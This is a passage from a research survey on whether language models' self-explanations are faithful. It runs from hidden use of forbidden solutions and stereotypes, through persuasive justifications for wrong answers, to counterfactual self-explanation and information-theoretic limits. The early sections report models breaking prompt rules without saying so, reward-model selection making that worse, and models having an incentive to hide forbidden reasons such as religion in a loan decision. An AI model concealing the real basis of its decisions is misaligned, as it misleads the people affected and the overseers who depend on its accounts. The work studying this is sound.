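In the Math Book setting, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a "math book" of three problems with solutions to two of them, including the one the model has to solve, but tells the model not to use the solutions. In BiasQA, the model chooses a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence, such as one about a client who hears a good review of a toolmaker's service. The prompt tells it not to rely on stereotypes about professions.

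To find out whether the model used the forbidden information anyway, the researchers replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". Another language model judged whether each explanation acknowledged the forbidden influence.

The 8B model broke the rules even without guidance from a reward model. When it always chose the most likely next word, access to the solutions raised its accuracy by 18.1 percentage points but its rate of acknowledgement by only 1.6. The researchers then had it write 16 responses to each prompt and let a reward model with 27 billion parameters pick the best:

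| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: correct answers | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book: explanations acknowledging the solutions | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Math Book: accuracy gained from the solutions | 18.8 points | 15.0 points |
| BiasQA: stereotypical answers | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| BiasQA: explanations acknowledging the stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |
| BiasQA: stereotyping added by the profession | 7.6 points | 20.9 points |

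The third row suggests that cheating on Math Book fell, even though accuracy rose. The benefit from the solutions dropped from 18.8 points to 15.0, so accuracy without them must have risen too, from about 56% to 79%. Acknowledgement fell by only roughly three responses in a test set of 254 problems. The chosen responses still benefited from the forbidden solutions and almost never acknowledged it. BiasQA is better evidence that selection made matters worse, because the influence of the profession nearly tripled while acknowledgement rose by only 7 points.

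The researchers also used the reward model's scores for training, through direct preference optimization. They sampled ten responses to each prompt and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't acknowledge the forbidden information and the answer fitted that information only when it was present. Based on the majority answer in 16 attempts, the share of unfaithful explanations rose from 27.2% to 33.9% in Math Book and from 14.1% to 25.0% in BiasQA. The effect depended on the reward model, since with a smaller one the share rose to 34.0% in Math Book but fell to 9.8% in BiasQA.

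Rewarding only correct answers can also make a model's reasoning less faithful. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning aimed at accuracy generally had this effect on vision-language models, which process images as well as text.

### Showing the reward model a causal test

Ferreira and colleagues address this by adding the missing information to the text that the reward model scores. They run the language model again without the forbidden solution or profession. If the answer changes, they append a sentence to the original response saying that it used the solutions or relied on a stereotype. They add this sentence even if the response already said so, so concealment no longer leads to a higher score.

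They tried two versions. The simple one adds the sentence whenever the answer changes. The stricter one adds it only if the original answer fitted the forbidden information and the new one doesn't. The stricter version excludes some accidental changes, but someone has to know in advance which answer the information favours.

When the 27B reward model chose the best of 16 responses, the stricter version closed 41% of the gap between having and not having the forbidden information in Math Book, and 71% in BiasQA. The simple version closed 9% and 32%. After preference training, the remedy worked well only in BiasQA:

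| Unfaithful explanations, majority of 16 attempts | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 27.2% | 14.1% |
| Trained with the ordinary reward model | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Trained with the simple version | 35.2% | 7.5% |
| Trained with the stricter version | 32.5% | 11.7% |

The remedy also works only if the researchers know which information is forbidden and can remove it cleanly. A lender could delete a sentence about religion from an application, but would find it harder to remove the formality of the applicant's writing. The BiasQA figures are less certain than the Math Book ones, because the model that judged acknowledgement matched the researchers' own labels 79% of the time on BiasQA and 95% on Math Book.

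### Persuading people of wrong answers

Preference training may also make mistakes harder to notice. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested an 8-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic problems at each stage of its general training. When a rater accepted a wrong answer without seeing the model's justification, they added the justification and had the answer rated again. The justifications led raters to reject 71.7% of these answers before preference training and 60.2% afterwards. The raters were language models, although they agreed moderately well with people in a separate check. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training makes the justifications for wrong answers more fluent and so removes clues to the error.

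Herrewijnen and colleagues cite three experiments as evidence that people find self-explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong. In all three, however, researchers chose the answer and told a language model to argue for it, so the text didn't explain a decision the model had made. The experiments can test whether people accept reasons that played no part in producing the answer, but they don't show how often a model's ordinary explanations mislead people.

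In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) picked a wrong but fairly reasonable answer to each of 500 common-sense questions. Raters scored how convincing each answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading an explanation that argued for it. GPT-4's explanations raised the average score by 0.57, from 2.96 to 3.53, while those from Claude and GPT-3.5 raised it by 0.06 and 0.10. The researchers use the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make wrong answers more convincing.

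The starting scores for the same wrong answers ranged from 2.96 to 3.74 across the three sets of ratings, and no explanation changed the scores by that much. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size. Raters also gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. An explanation can support a wrong answer without stating anything false, and another model checking for persuasive techniques found selective evidence in 79 of 100 GPT-4 explanations.

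*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) also included right answers. GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against a right and a wrong answer to each of 100 questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and compared them with ratings from an earlier study that showed no arguments.

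| Change in average rating (social / general) | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for the answer | −0.26 / −0.44 | +0.47 / +0.45 |
| Argument against the answer | −1.39 / −1.08 | −0.49 / −0.45 |
| Both arguments | −0.75 / −0.65 | +0.05 / −0.17 |

People could answer these questions well without help, and an argument for the right answer made that answer seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious. Right answers still got higher ratings than wrong ones, but supporting arguments reduced the difference from 1.76 to 1.03 points on the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the others.

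In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 participants each saw 40 questions on subjects such as medicine, business and law, along with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and reported what they based it on. When they relied on the explanation, as they reported doing in about 65% of cases, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with averages of 4.53 and 4.59. The gap was wider when they relied on their own knowledge, with averages of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Trust in wrong answers was also about a point lower on easy questions than on hard ones.

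In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, trust based on explanations hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They had already discarded the explanations that seemed least trustworthy, so this result is closer to a worst case. The experiment does not show whether the explanations increased trust, because no group saw answers without explanations.

Palod and colleagues did include such a group, and they used real answers from DeepSeek-R1. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems that few could solve alone. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

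| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the reasoning and the one-sided explanations were persuasive but not informative, but their figures only partly support this. Both raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points. The reasoning had no effect on acceptance of wrong answers, and the one-sided explanations raised it by less than 4 points, which is about four judgements with 25 people in each group.

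People accepted more answers when they found the reasoning helpful, but they did not judge answers correctly more often. They accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly when they found the reasoning helpful, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful.

### When explanations help people catch errors

Explanations helped people in one experiment. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with an AI's suggested answers, four of which were wrong. When people saw only a wrong suggestion, they rejected it and found the right answer 27.5% of the time. With an explanation from ChatGPT-5, they did so 47.5% of the time. The explanations also raised the share of correct suggestions that people followed from 62.5%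 to 89.2%, and overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. Explanations written by experts helped less.

The benefit didn't extend to visual puzzles. In a separate study, 27 people gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then saw an explanation, with a chance to revise at each step. The suggestion raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but made people more confident. A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, so a bad step can reveal the error. Checking a verbal account of a pattern against the shapes is harder.

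Other studies suggest that people do better when they have evidence they can check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants verified AI-generated answers against documents. Those given relevant passages worked faster than those given the full document and did about as well. Those given a language model's explanation were also quick, but they trusted the AI too much and made more mistakes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people relied mainly on the evidence behind the AI's output, though they found explanations useful as signs of where the system might be unreliable.

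Readers in Palod and colleagues' study accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, but in Palta and colleagues' study such arguments made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. Palta's raters started with good intuitions, which the arguments disturbed, whereas most of Palod's readers started with little idea of the answer and could learn from an objection.

All of these experiments measure whether people can tell that an answer is wrong. It is harder to tell when an explanation misreports how the model reached its answer. The loan applicant can check whether the debt is $10,000, but neither the letter nor the applicant's records show whether the debt affected the decision.

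### When a plausible explanation is also accurate

An explanation can be both plausible and faithful. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a model that solves 2x + 5 = 15 by subtracting 5 from both sides and then dividing by 2. If the model needs to write out these steps to get the answer, its explanation matches what a teacher would expect and also shows how it reached the result. Because models learn from human writing and many tasks have one obvious method, a capable model may often use the same reasons a person would. In those cases, an explanation that sounds human is also accurate.

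Mayne and colleagues' experiment with swapped explanations offers some support for this. The outside models could only suggest plausible reasons, yet their explanations helped a predictor almost as much as the original model's own, so plausible reasons were usually informative in those tasks.

This agreement does not hold when the model's reason is unusual. The scoring model trained on old German loans, for instance, counted the lack of a checking account in the applicant's favour. A faithful explanation would include that fact, but readers would find it strange and no loan officer would have written it. An explanation that left the fact out or reversed it would score better both in ratings and in comparisons with human explanations. A reward model trained on people's preferences would probably also score it higher.

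A model may also have an incentive to hide unwelcome reasons. If a lender tells a model to ignore religion, an explanation that cites religion visibly violates that instruction, like the admissions that lost points in Ferreira and colleagues' test. An explanation that cites the debt-to-income ratio looks acceptable whether or not religion made the difference. Applicants refused for a forbidden reason therefore have the strongest grounds for complaint but are the least likely to learn the reason from the explanation.

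Some evidence doesn't fit the idea that models generally hide embarrassing reasons. In Young's study, models acknowledged an answer leaked without permission more often than a professor's opinion. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations were no more likely to mislead when race, sex or age was changed. An explicit ban may be what matters, since Ferreira and colleagues' reward model penalized admissions only when the prompt had explicitly forbidden the solutions. If so, adding a ban to Young's prompts should make models acknowledge the leaked answer less often.

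## Explaining why this answer and not another

An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" could mean several things, and an explanation that answers one of them accurately and convincingly may be useless for another.

### The foil behind the question

Someone once asked Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied that banks were where the money was. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, use the story to introduce foils. The questioner wondered why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

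In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton uses the example of a famine in India. A drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in another year. The government's failure to store food might explain why India had a famine when other countries with the same drought did not. Both are causes of the famine, but which one explains it depends on the foil, the alternative to which the famine is compared.

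Lipton proposes that a contrastive explanation must cite a cause that made the difference between what happened and the foil, the alternative that did not happen. Often this is a cause of the event that has no counterpart for the foil. He argues that explaining an event does not always explain why a given alternative failed to happen. Rising temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass.

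The same applies to the loan. Suppose the lender approves applications that score 60 or more, sends those from 50 to 59 to a loan officer and refuses the rest. The applicant scored 45 and was refused. With no debt, the score would have been 53 and the application would have gone to a loan officer. With a credit score of 700, it would have been 62 and the lender would have approved the loan.

The debt explains why the lender refused the application rather than sending it to a human, because without the debt a loan officer would have seen the file. The credit score, not the debt, explains why the lender refused the application rather than approving it, since the applicant would have fallen short of 60 even without the debt. Under a different policy, the two explanations could have even less in common. If the lender refers only applications with conflicting documents, the reason it didn't refer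 this one is that the documents agreed, which has nothing to do with the applicant's finances.

The applicant might also mean "Why me, when you approved my brother?" or "Why now, when you approved me last year?" The foil in these questions really happened, so *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) calls them bi-factual, unlike questions about a hypothetical foil such as approval. The lender can answer by comparing the two real files and ignoring whatever they share. Hilton (1991) says that a condition that holds in both cases has no explanatory value, so if the brother also owes $10,000, the debt alone can't be the answer.

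Miller (2017) brought these ideas to computer science in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology. He argues that people usually ask for an explanation when something surprises them, and that the foil is what they had expected. He also argues that explaining a contrast is more practical than giving a complete explanation, because it requires only the differences between two cases rather than every cause.

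Lipton makes a similar point about a car that belches black smoke. A complete list of causes would include many that the engine needs to run, so removing one of them might only stop the car. Someone who wants to repair it needs to know why it is smoking rather than running normally.

Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber don't think every "why" question has a foil. They make an exception for questions asked out of curiosity, such as how some fact fits into the world. Victor Gijsbers argues that real explanations cover only a limited set of contrasts, and that recognizing this leaves the two sides with no substantial disagreement. On either view, a refused loan applicant's question has a foil, which is the approval they had hoped for.

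Two cases seldom differ in only one way, and Lipton doesn't settle what an explanation should include when several differences matter or pull in opposite directions. For example, approved applicants may have better credit, higher incomes and smaller debts than a rejected applicant, but shorter employment histories.

### The nearest input that changes the decision

Computer scientists often avoid this problem by looking for the smallest set of changes that would have produced the foil. The result is a counterfactual explanation. If f is the model, x is the application and q is the foil, then the counterfactual is the input x\* that solves

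minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = q

where d measures how far apart two inputs are. When a model has only two possible answers, the condition is simply that the answer changes. The lender above has three, so the nearest input that leads to approval and the nearest one that leads to a loan officer are different inputs.

One common choice for d is Gower's distance. For each numerical feature, it divides the change by the feature's full range, and then it averages the results over all p features:

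d(x, x′) = (1/p) × Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ

A counterfactual is valid if the model really gives the other answer when it receives the changed input. It is minimal if no closer input would do the same. Its excess distance is how far it goes beyond the nearest valid one:

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x\*)

Suppose incomes in the lender's files run from $20,000 to $120,000, and the nearest approved version of the application has an income of $40,000 and the same credit score, debt and employment. A chatbot could give the applicant any of these answers:

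| "You would have been approved with an income of..." | Valid? | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | No | – |
| $40,000 | Yes | 0 |
| $43,000 | Yes | 0.0075 |
| $120,000 | Yes | 0.20 |

The first answer is false. An applicant who reapplied after finding a job that paid $5,000 more would be refused again. The last is true but almost useless. Nearly any lender would prefer an income of $120,000, so the answer reveals very little about this lender's model, and it may lead someone who is $15,000 short to give up. An explanation needs to be both true and informative, because it can easily be one without the other.

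The nearest valid input can also be uninformative. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) points out the connection with adversarial examples, which are tiny edits that make a model change a correct answer to a wrong one. If deleting a comma turns a refusal into an approval, the edit is valid and minimal, but it exposes a flaw in the model and gives the applicant no sensible reason for the refusal. The paper also notes that contrastive explanations don't have to be counterfactuals. "Your credit score made the difference between refusal and approval" is contrastive but doesn't specify a changed input.

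### Asking models where their own cut-offs lie

When a language model makes the decision, the applicant can ask it what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests how good the replies are. A decision boundary, such as the $40,000 cut-off, separates inputs that get one answer from inputs that get the other.

Finding the nearest valid input is normally impractical because there are too many inputs to try, so the researchers built three small datasets that contain every combination of values for two to four features. In the first, a model predicts from age and education whether a person earns more than $50,000. In the second, it predicts from floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors whether a house costs more than $1.5 million. The third is about heart disease. Each dataset has between 1,600 and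 1,936 inputs, and the researchers collected every model's answer to each one. They could then look up whether a proposed counterfactual was valid and how far it overshot.

After each answer, the model was asked to revise the input so that its answer would have been different. In a separate run, it was asked for the smallest revision that would do this and was told how to calculate Gower's distance. The seven models tested were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3.

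| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid when asked freely, average of seven models | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Valid when asked for the smallest change, average | 36% | 20% | 27% |
| o3: valid when asked freely | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3: excess distance when asked freely | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| o3: valid when asked for the smallest change | 50% | 40% | 32% |

An excess distance of 1 would span the whole dataset. On the income task, 0.16 means changing a person's age by about 25 years more than necessary. When o3 had to push a house's price above $1.5 million, 46% of its revisions were the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors.

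When the models tried to make the smallest change, they usually stopped short of the boundary. Their valid answers were very close to it (o3's excess distance was 0.01 to 0.02), but this average leaves out the failures. Many of the successes started from inputs already near the boundary, where a small edit was enough. Models found the exact nearest input 3% of the time when asked freely and 15% of the time when asked for the smallest change. No model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

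The pattern held with three other measures of distance and with 20 rewordings of each request, which the researchers tried on Llama 3.3 70B. They then looked for a cause.

An unstable decision boundary does not seem to explain most of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid counterfactuals. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times and ran the model with more randomness, its answers varied only within a narrow band, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 wordings.

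Trouble working out which change is smallest may have held some of the models back. Asked which of four houses was closest to a fifth, Llama, Gemma, Claude and GPT-4.1 were right 58% to 72% of the time. The reasoning models were right 98% to 100% of the time, but their counterfactuals were no more reliable overall.

The most likely cause is that the models didn't try to predict their own answers. The researchers found no attempt to do so in 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces about house prices. The model reasoned about what makes houses expensive and treated the boundary as belonging to another system it couldn't inspect. The researchers then gave it a six-step plan that required it to predict its own answer for at least five candidates. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and excess distance also rose. The model now predicted its own answers, but often wrongly. Mayne, Kearns and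 colleagues suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its answer in a separate conversation.

A lender can find the income cut-off by rerunning the model with different incomes instead of relying on the model's guess. If a higher income never hurts an application and $120,000 would be enough for approval, seven reruns that each halve the remaining range will locate the cut-off to within $1,000. The search takes many more reruns when several features change together.

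### Why film reviews gave better results

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether a film review was positive or negative and, in a separate task, whether one sentence followed from another. Each model gave an answer, edited the text as little as possible to reverse that answer, and classified the edited text afresh.

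The study defines faithfulness as the share of edits that reverse the model's answer, which Mayne, Kearns and colleagues call validity. Faithfulness rose steeply with model size. On film reviews, the smallest Llama reversed its answer with 4% of its edits and the largest with 89%. Across all the settings, faithfulness rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also made more of their edits to words that people had marked as evidence for the answer.

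That average doesn't show that success levels off in larger models. With the plain prompt, going from 32 billion to 72 billion parameters raised Qwen's success on film reviews from 92% to 94% and lowered it on the sentence task from 95% to 94%. This helps to reconcile the two studies, because Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, who saw no clear benefit from more capable models, tested none with fewer than 27 billion parameters.

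A more important difference between the tasks is how precisely the model must locate the point at which its answer changes. In Kalyvas and colleagues' tests with the plain prompt, Llama 3.1 70B reversed its own answer 82% to 87% of the time. The similar Llama 3.3 70B did so only 10% to 25% of the time when Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked for the smallest change. A model can reverse its verdict on a film review by replacing "dull" with "engaging", without identifying how dull a film must be before the verdict changes. With house prices, it has to identify whether the boundary lies at 6,000 square feet or 6,500.

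The two studies also measure minimality differently. Kalyvas and colleagues score how much of the original text the edit keeps. In their prompts' example, "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." This reverses the verdict, but replacing a single word might have been enough. An edit can also keep almost all of a long review and still go far past the boundary. Their measure can't detect this, because nobody knows the nearest valid text, and they say they don't claim to have found it.

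A loan application is mostly numbers with cut-offs, so the less encouraging results are more relevant to it. The newest model in either study is o3, released in April 2025, and newer models could do better.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking a model to list the words behind its answer before editing them. Of the three prompts they compared, this one produced the closest edits and the best match with human evidence, each in 15 of 20 settings. They conclude that listing the words first made the edits look better while making them less faithful. Their figures support the first claim more clearly than the second. Edits from this prompt reversed the model's answer in 62.9% of cases on average, compared with 61.8% for the plain prompt and 65.4% for a prompt that kept the original question and answer in the conversation. But for Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or more, listing the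 words first did worse than the plain prompt on both tasks. With the largest model, success on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%. An explanation that edits the words a person would have chosen is therefore no more likely to be right about the model, and may be less likely.

### When the answer is free text

Suppose the applicant asks a chatbot whether to apply again, and it writes three paragraphs advising them to wait a year. The chatbot could have written countless other things, so there is no list of alternatives from which to pick a foil. It is also not obvious when changing the question has changed the answer, because adding a single word might alter the wording of all three paragraphs without altering the advice.

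The applicant may also ask "Why?" without stating the foil. Besch and Gerstenberg tested whether language models can guess what people mean by such questions. They wrote 15 short scenes, each followed by a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?" One group of participants chose among three possible meanings, such as why Sally opened the window rather than turning on the air conditioning. Other groups judged what was likely to happen next, which alternative was most similar to what happened, and what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead predicted the chosen meaning best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for what was likely to happen next. People seem to infer the foil by looking back from the outcome and considering what else could have happened.

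Llama 3.1 70B picked the most popular human choice in 12 of the 15 scenes and GPT-5.2 in 10. Two models with 7 billion parameters did so in 6 and 5, about what random guessing would give. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they question a chatbot. A chatbot could also ask for it, with a question such as "Do you mean why I didn't suggest applying now, or why a year and not six months?" Answering would take the applicant a few seconds.

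Once the foil is known, or at least the kind of difference that matters, software can search for a contrast. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, replace the fixed list of answers with a scoring function chosen by the user. For an original prompt x₀, their method looks for a new prompt x that solves

minimize f(x₀, x) subject to g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ

Here f counts the edits to the prompt, LLM(x) is the model's response to x, and g scores how the new response differs from the old one. If g measures contradiction, the method looks for the fewest edits that make the model contradict its first response by at least the threshold δ. g can also measure whether the new response is less helpful.

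The simpler of the two algorithms splits the prompt into short pieces. It hides one piece at a time, has a second language model fill the gap, and sends each edited prompt to the model it is explaining. If no response scores above the threshold, it keeps the best edit and tries changing another piece as well. This takes many queries when the prompt is long, so the main algorithm limits the number of queries. It starts from a range of edits, some to the original prompt and some to earlier variations, and uses more of its queries on the promising ones.

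In one example, Llama 3.1 8B answered a question about right-wing conservatism by suggesting that political trends are complex. When the search removed "right-wing" from the question, the model gave the opposite answer. In another example, the model gave an informative reply when asked about the most important part of its job, but not when asked about the worst part.

Luss and colleagues compared the search with asking a language model to edit the prompt so that the response would change. The search found far more contradictions. This fits the results on house prices, since trying an edit is more reliable than guessing its effect. But neither algorithm guarantees the smallest edit. When *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) allowed changes only at a few chosen words, the edited texts stayed closest to the originals, but the method found the fewest counterfactuals.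 A contradiction is also not always the contrast the applicant had in mind. For example, a reply that still advises waiting but contradicts the first one about interest rates could score well.

The formula also treats a model's response to a prompt as fixed, although a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, deal with this by collecting 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In their system, CHIVE, one language model reads another's responses and flags an unexpected behaviour. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each with an edited prompt, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

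Gemma 3 27B, for example, had to explain code that produces random whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses it gave the wrong range, typically 2 to 9. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although "max" was not the largest number the code could produce. After the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. In another case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted".

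These explanations of whole texts are contrastive because each compares the response with a specific foil, such as the correct range or a comedy. Some changes are hard to explain this way. For example, a small rewording may change the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna for no identifiable reason. Karvonen and colleagues filter such cases out of their test set because they don't expect any current explanation to predict them.

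An investigation costs one or two dollars with a leading model, which a developer can easily afford but which would be expensive to spend on every chatbot reply. Karvonen and colleagues used the results of their experiments to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. A predictor had to judge whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Anyone with access to the model could run the edit instead, but a tool that explained the behaviour should have made the predictions more accurate, and none of the three did. Their output usually mentioned both what was edited and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour did one tool's output explicitly state that what was edited caused it.

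Training worked better. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own conversations and trained them to say whether a given edit would change their behaviour, a skill DeepSeek-R1 lacked with house prices. The models improved substantially, even on kinds of prompts absent from their training. But they only had to judge edits that someone else had suggested. An applicant who asks "Why?" needs a model to explain its behaviour from scratch, and training models to do that gave weaker and mixed results.

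## How much an explanation can leave out

Even if a model could report everything that influenced a refusal, the applicant couldn't use the full report, because people can read and remember only so much. A comprehensible explanation must therefore leave some of those influences out. Herrera writes that a faithful explanation avoids simplification, but any reply short enough to read will simplify. A workable standard has to separate omissions that matter from those that don't, and whether an omission matters depends on what readers understand from the parts that remain.

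### Measuring whether readers understand

The easiest way to measure comprehension is to ask people whether they understood. Researchers can also give them a task, such as a simulatability test in which people predict the model's outputs. They can then count errors, time the participants and ask how much mental effort the task took, which psychologists call cognitive load. Speed alone is weak evidence of comprehension, since people can read an explanation quickly and draw the wrong conclusion.

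*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) scores users on prediction accuracy, understanding of the model and ability to identify where the model makes large errors. It uses a survey to measure trust, satisfaction and cognitive load. It includes separate questions about the model because people may predict well from their own knowledge of the subject.

People's survey answers about explanations often don't match their performance on tasks. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a review of user studies whose results were often inconsistent across trust, understanding and performance. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites work in which how explainable people found a system correlated strongly with their trust in it but only modestly with their accuracy.

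Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, ran a controlled test with 200 people. Participants saw charts of artificial data over time and predicted whether a simulated AI would choose Class A or Class B. General knowledge was no help. Each chart had a highlighted stretch that supposedly showed what the AI had relied on. Depending on the group, the highlighting overlapped with the stretch the AI had actually used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each person had 20 practice rounds with feedback and 20 test rounds without.

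People predicted less accurately at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did well above chance, so people can still fail to understand a fully faithful explanation.

In exploratory analyses, Baer and colleagues found that some people who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Prediction tasks can therefore overstate understanding. People's ratings of their own understanding were less reliable still, because they tracked accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. A loan applicant cannot tell whether an explanation is fully correct, so feeling that they understand it is an unreliable sign that they do.

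### Why a short explanation can't cover every case

Suppose a lender considers four yes-or-no facts: whether the applicant has missed a payment, has a large debt, has a low income and has a steady job. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. A decision rule approves or refuses each one, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. But there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible explanations of ten bits, the equivalent of ten yes-or-no answers, so an average of 64 rules must share each explanation. For instance, ten bits could give the decision for ten combinations. The other six would be left open, so 2⁶ = 64 rules would fit the explanation.

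A particular lender's rule may still be easy to explain. "Refuse anyone who has missed a payment" is one of the 65,536 rules and takes seven words. But no way of writing explanations can make all the rules short, and the length needed grows quickly with the number of facts. With 20 yes-or-no facts, singling out an arbitrary rule takes more than a million bits.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a limit that applies to each model individually. It measures the complexity of a model f by K(f), the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces all its outputs. An explanation is another function, g, which also gives an output for every input. The theorem is:

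if K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. The proof is short. Suppose g matched f on every input. The program for g would then also be a program for f, so the shortest program for f could be no longer than the one for g. That contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

The theorem assumes that the explanation must stand in for the entire model, which is much more than an applicant asks of it. It also guarantees only one disagreement, which might concern a combination of facts that no real applicant has. K can't be computed in general, so a lender can't use it to determine how short an explanation may be.

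### When the reader needs only one case

An applicant usually needs to know how the rule works for applications close to their own. In the example with four facts, four other combinations differ from the applicant's in one fact and six differ in two. Ten bits are exactly enough to give the decisions for these combinations, one bit for each. Rao proves more generally that, at a given level of complexity, the best explanation of a model's behaviour near one input has a worst-case error no larger than the best explanation of the whole model has.

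Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that many popular methods don't deliver this benefit. They compare all the models that could have produced a given decision with those that also fit the explanation. They call an explanation informative if the second group allows fewer patterns of decisions on a random sample of other cases. For models of tabular data, they prove that SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size. SHAP values become informative if the reader knows that the tree has only a few levels.

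Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. If a search finds that the model would approve an income of $43,000, the applicant learns about only that income. Without some limit on how erratically the model can behave, the applicant can't infer what it would decide at $42,000 or $44,000. A guarantee that the model would refuse every application closer to the original is more useful because it covers all of those applications.

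Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about how stable the model is. For a loan, that could be a sentence such as "With everything else unchanged, the model would refuse this application at any income below $40,000 and approve it at any income above that." This is hardly longer than a single counterfactual but covers every income. The lender would have to verify the claim before making it.

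Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit that applies even to explanations of a single case. Leaving out a constant and a term that grows only with the logarithm of the explanation's length, it is

−log Q(y|x) + length of the explanation ≥ C(y|x)

Here y is the correct output for the input x, Q(y|x) is the probability that the model outputs y when given x, and C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. The first term is small when the model performs well. An explanation is completely faithful if a computer could use it to calculate the probability of every possible output.

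The inequality follows from data compression. With those probabilities, a program can pick out y using a code of about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces y, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest such program. If a model is good at producing long, complicated outputs, completely faithful explanations of them must be long too. Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete.

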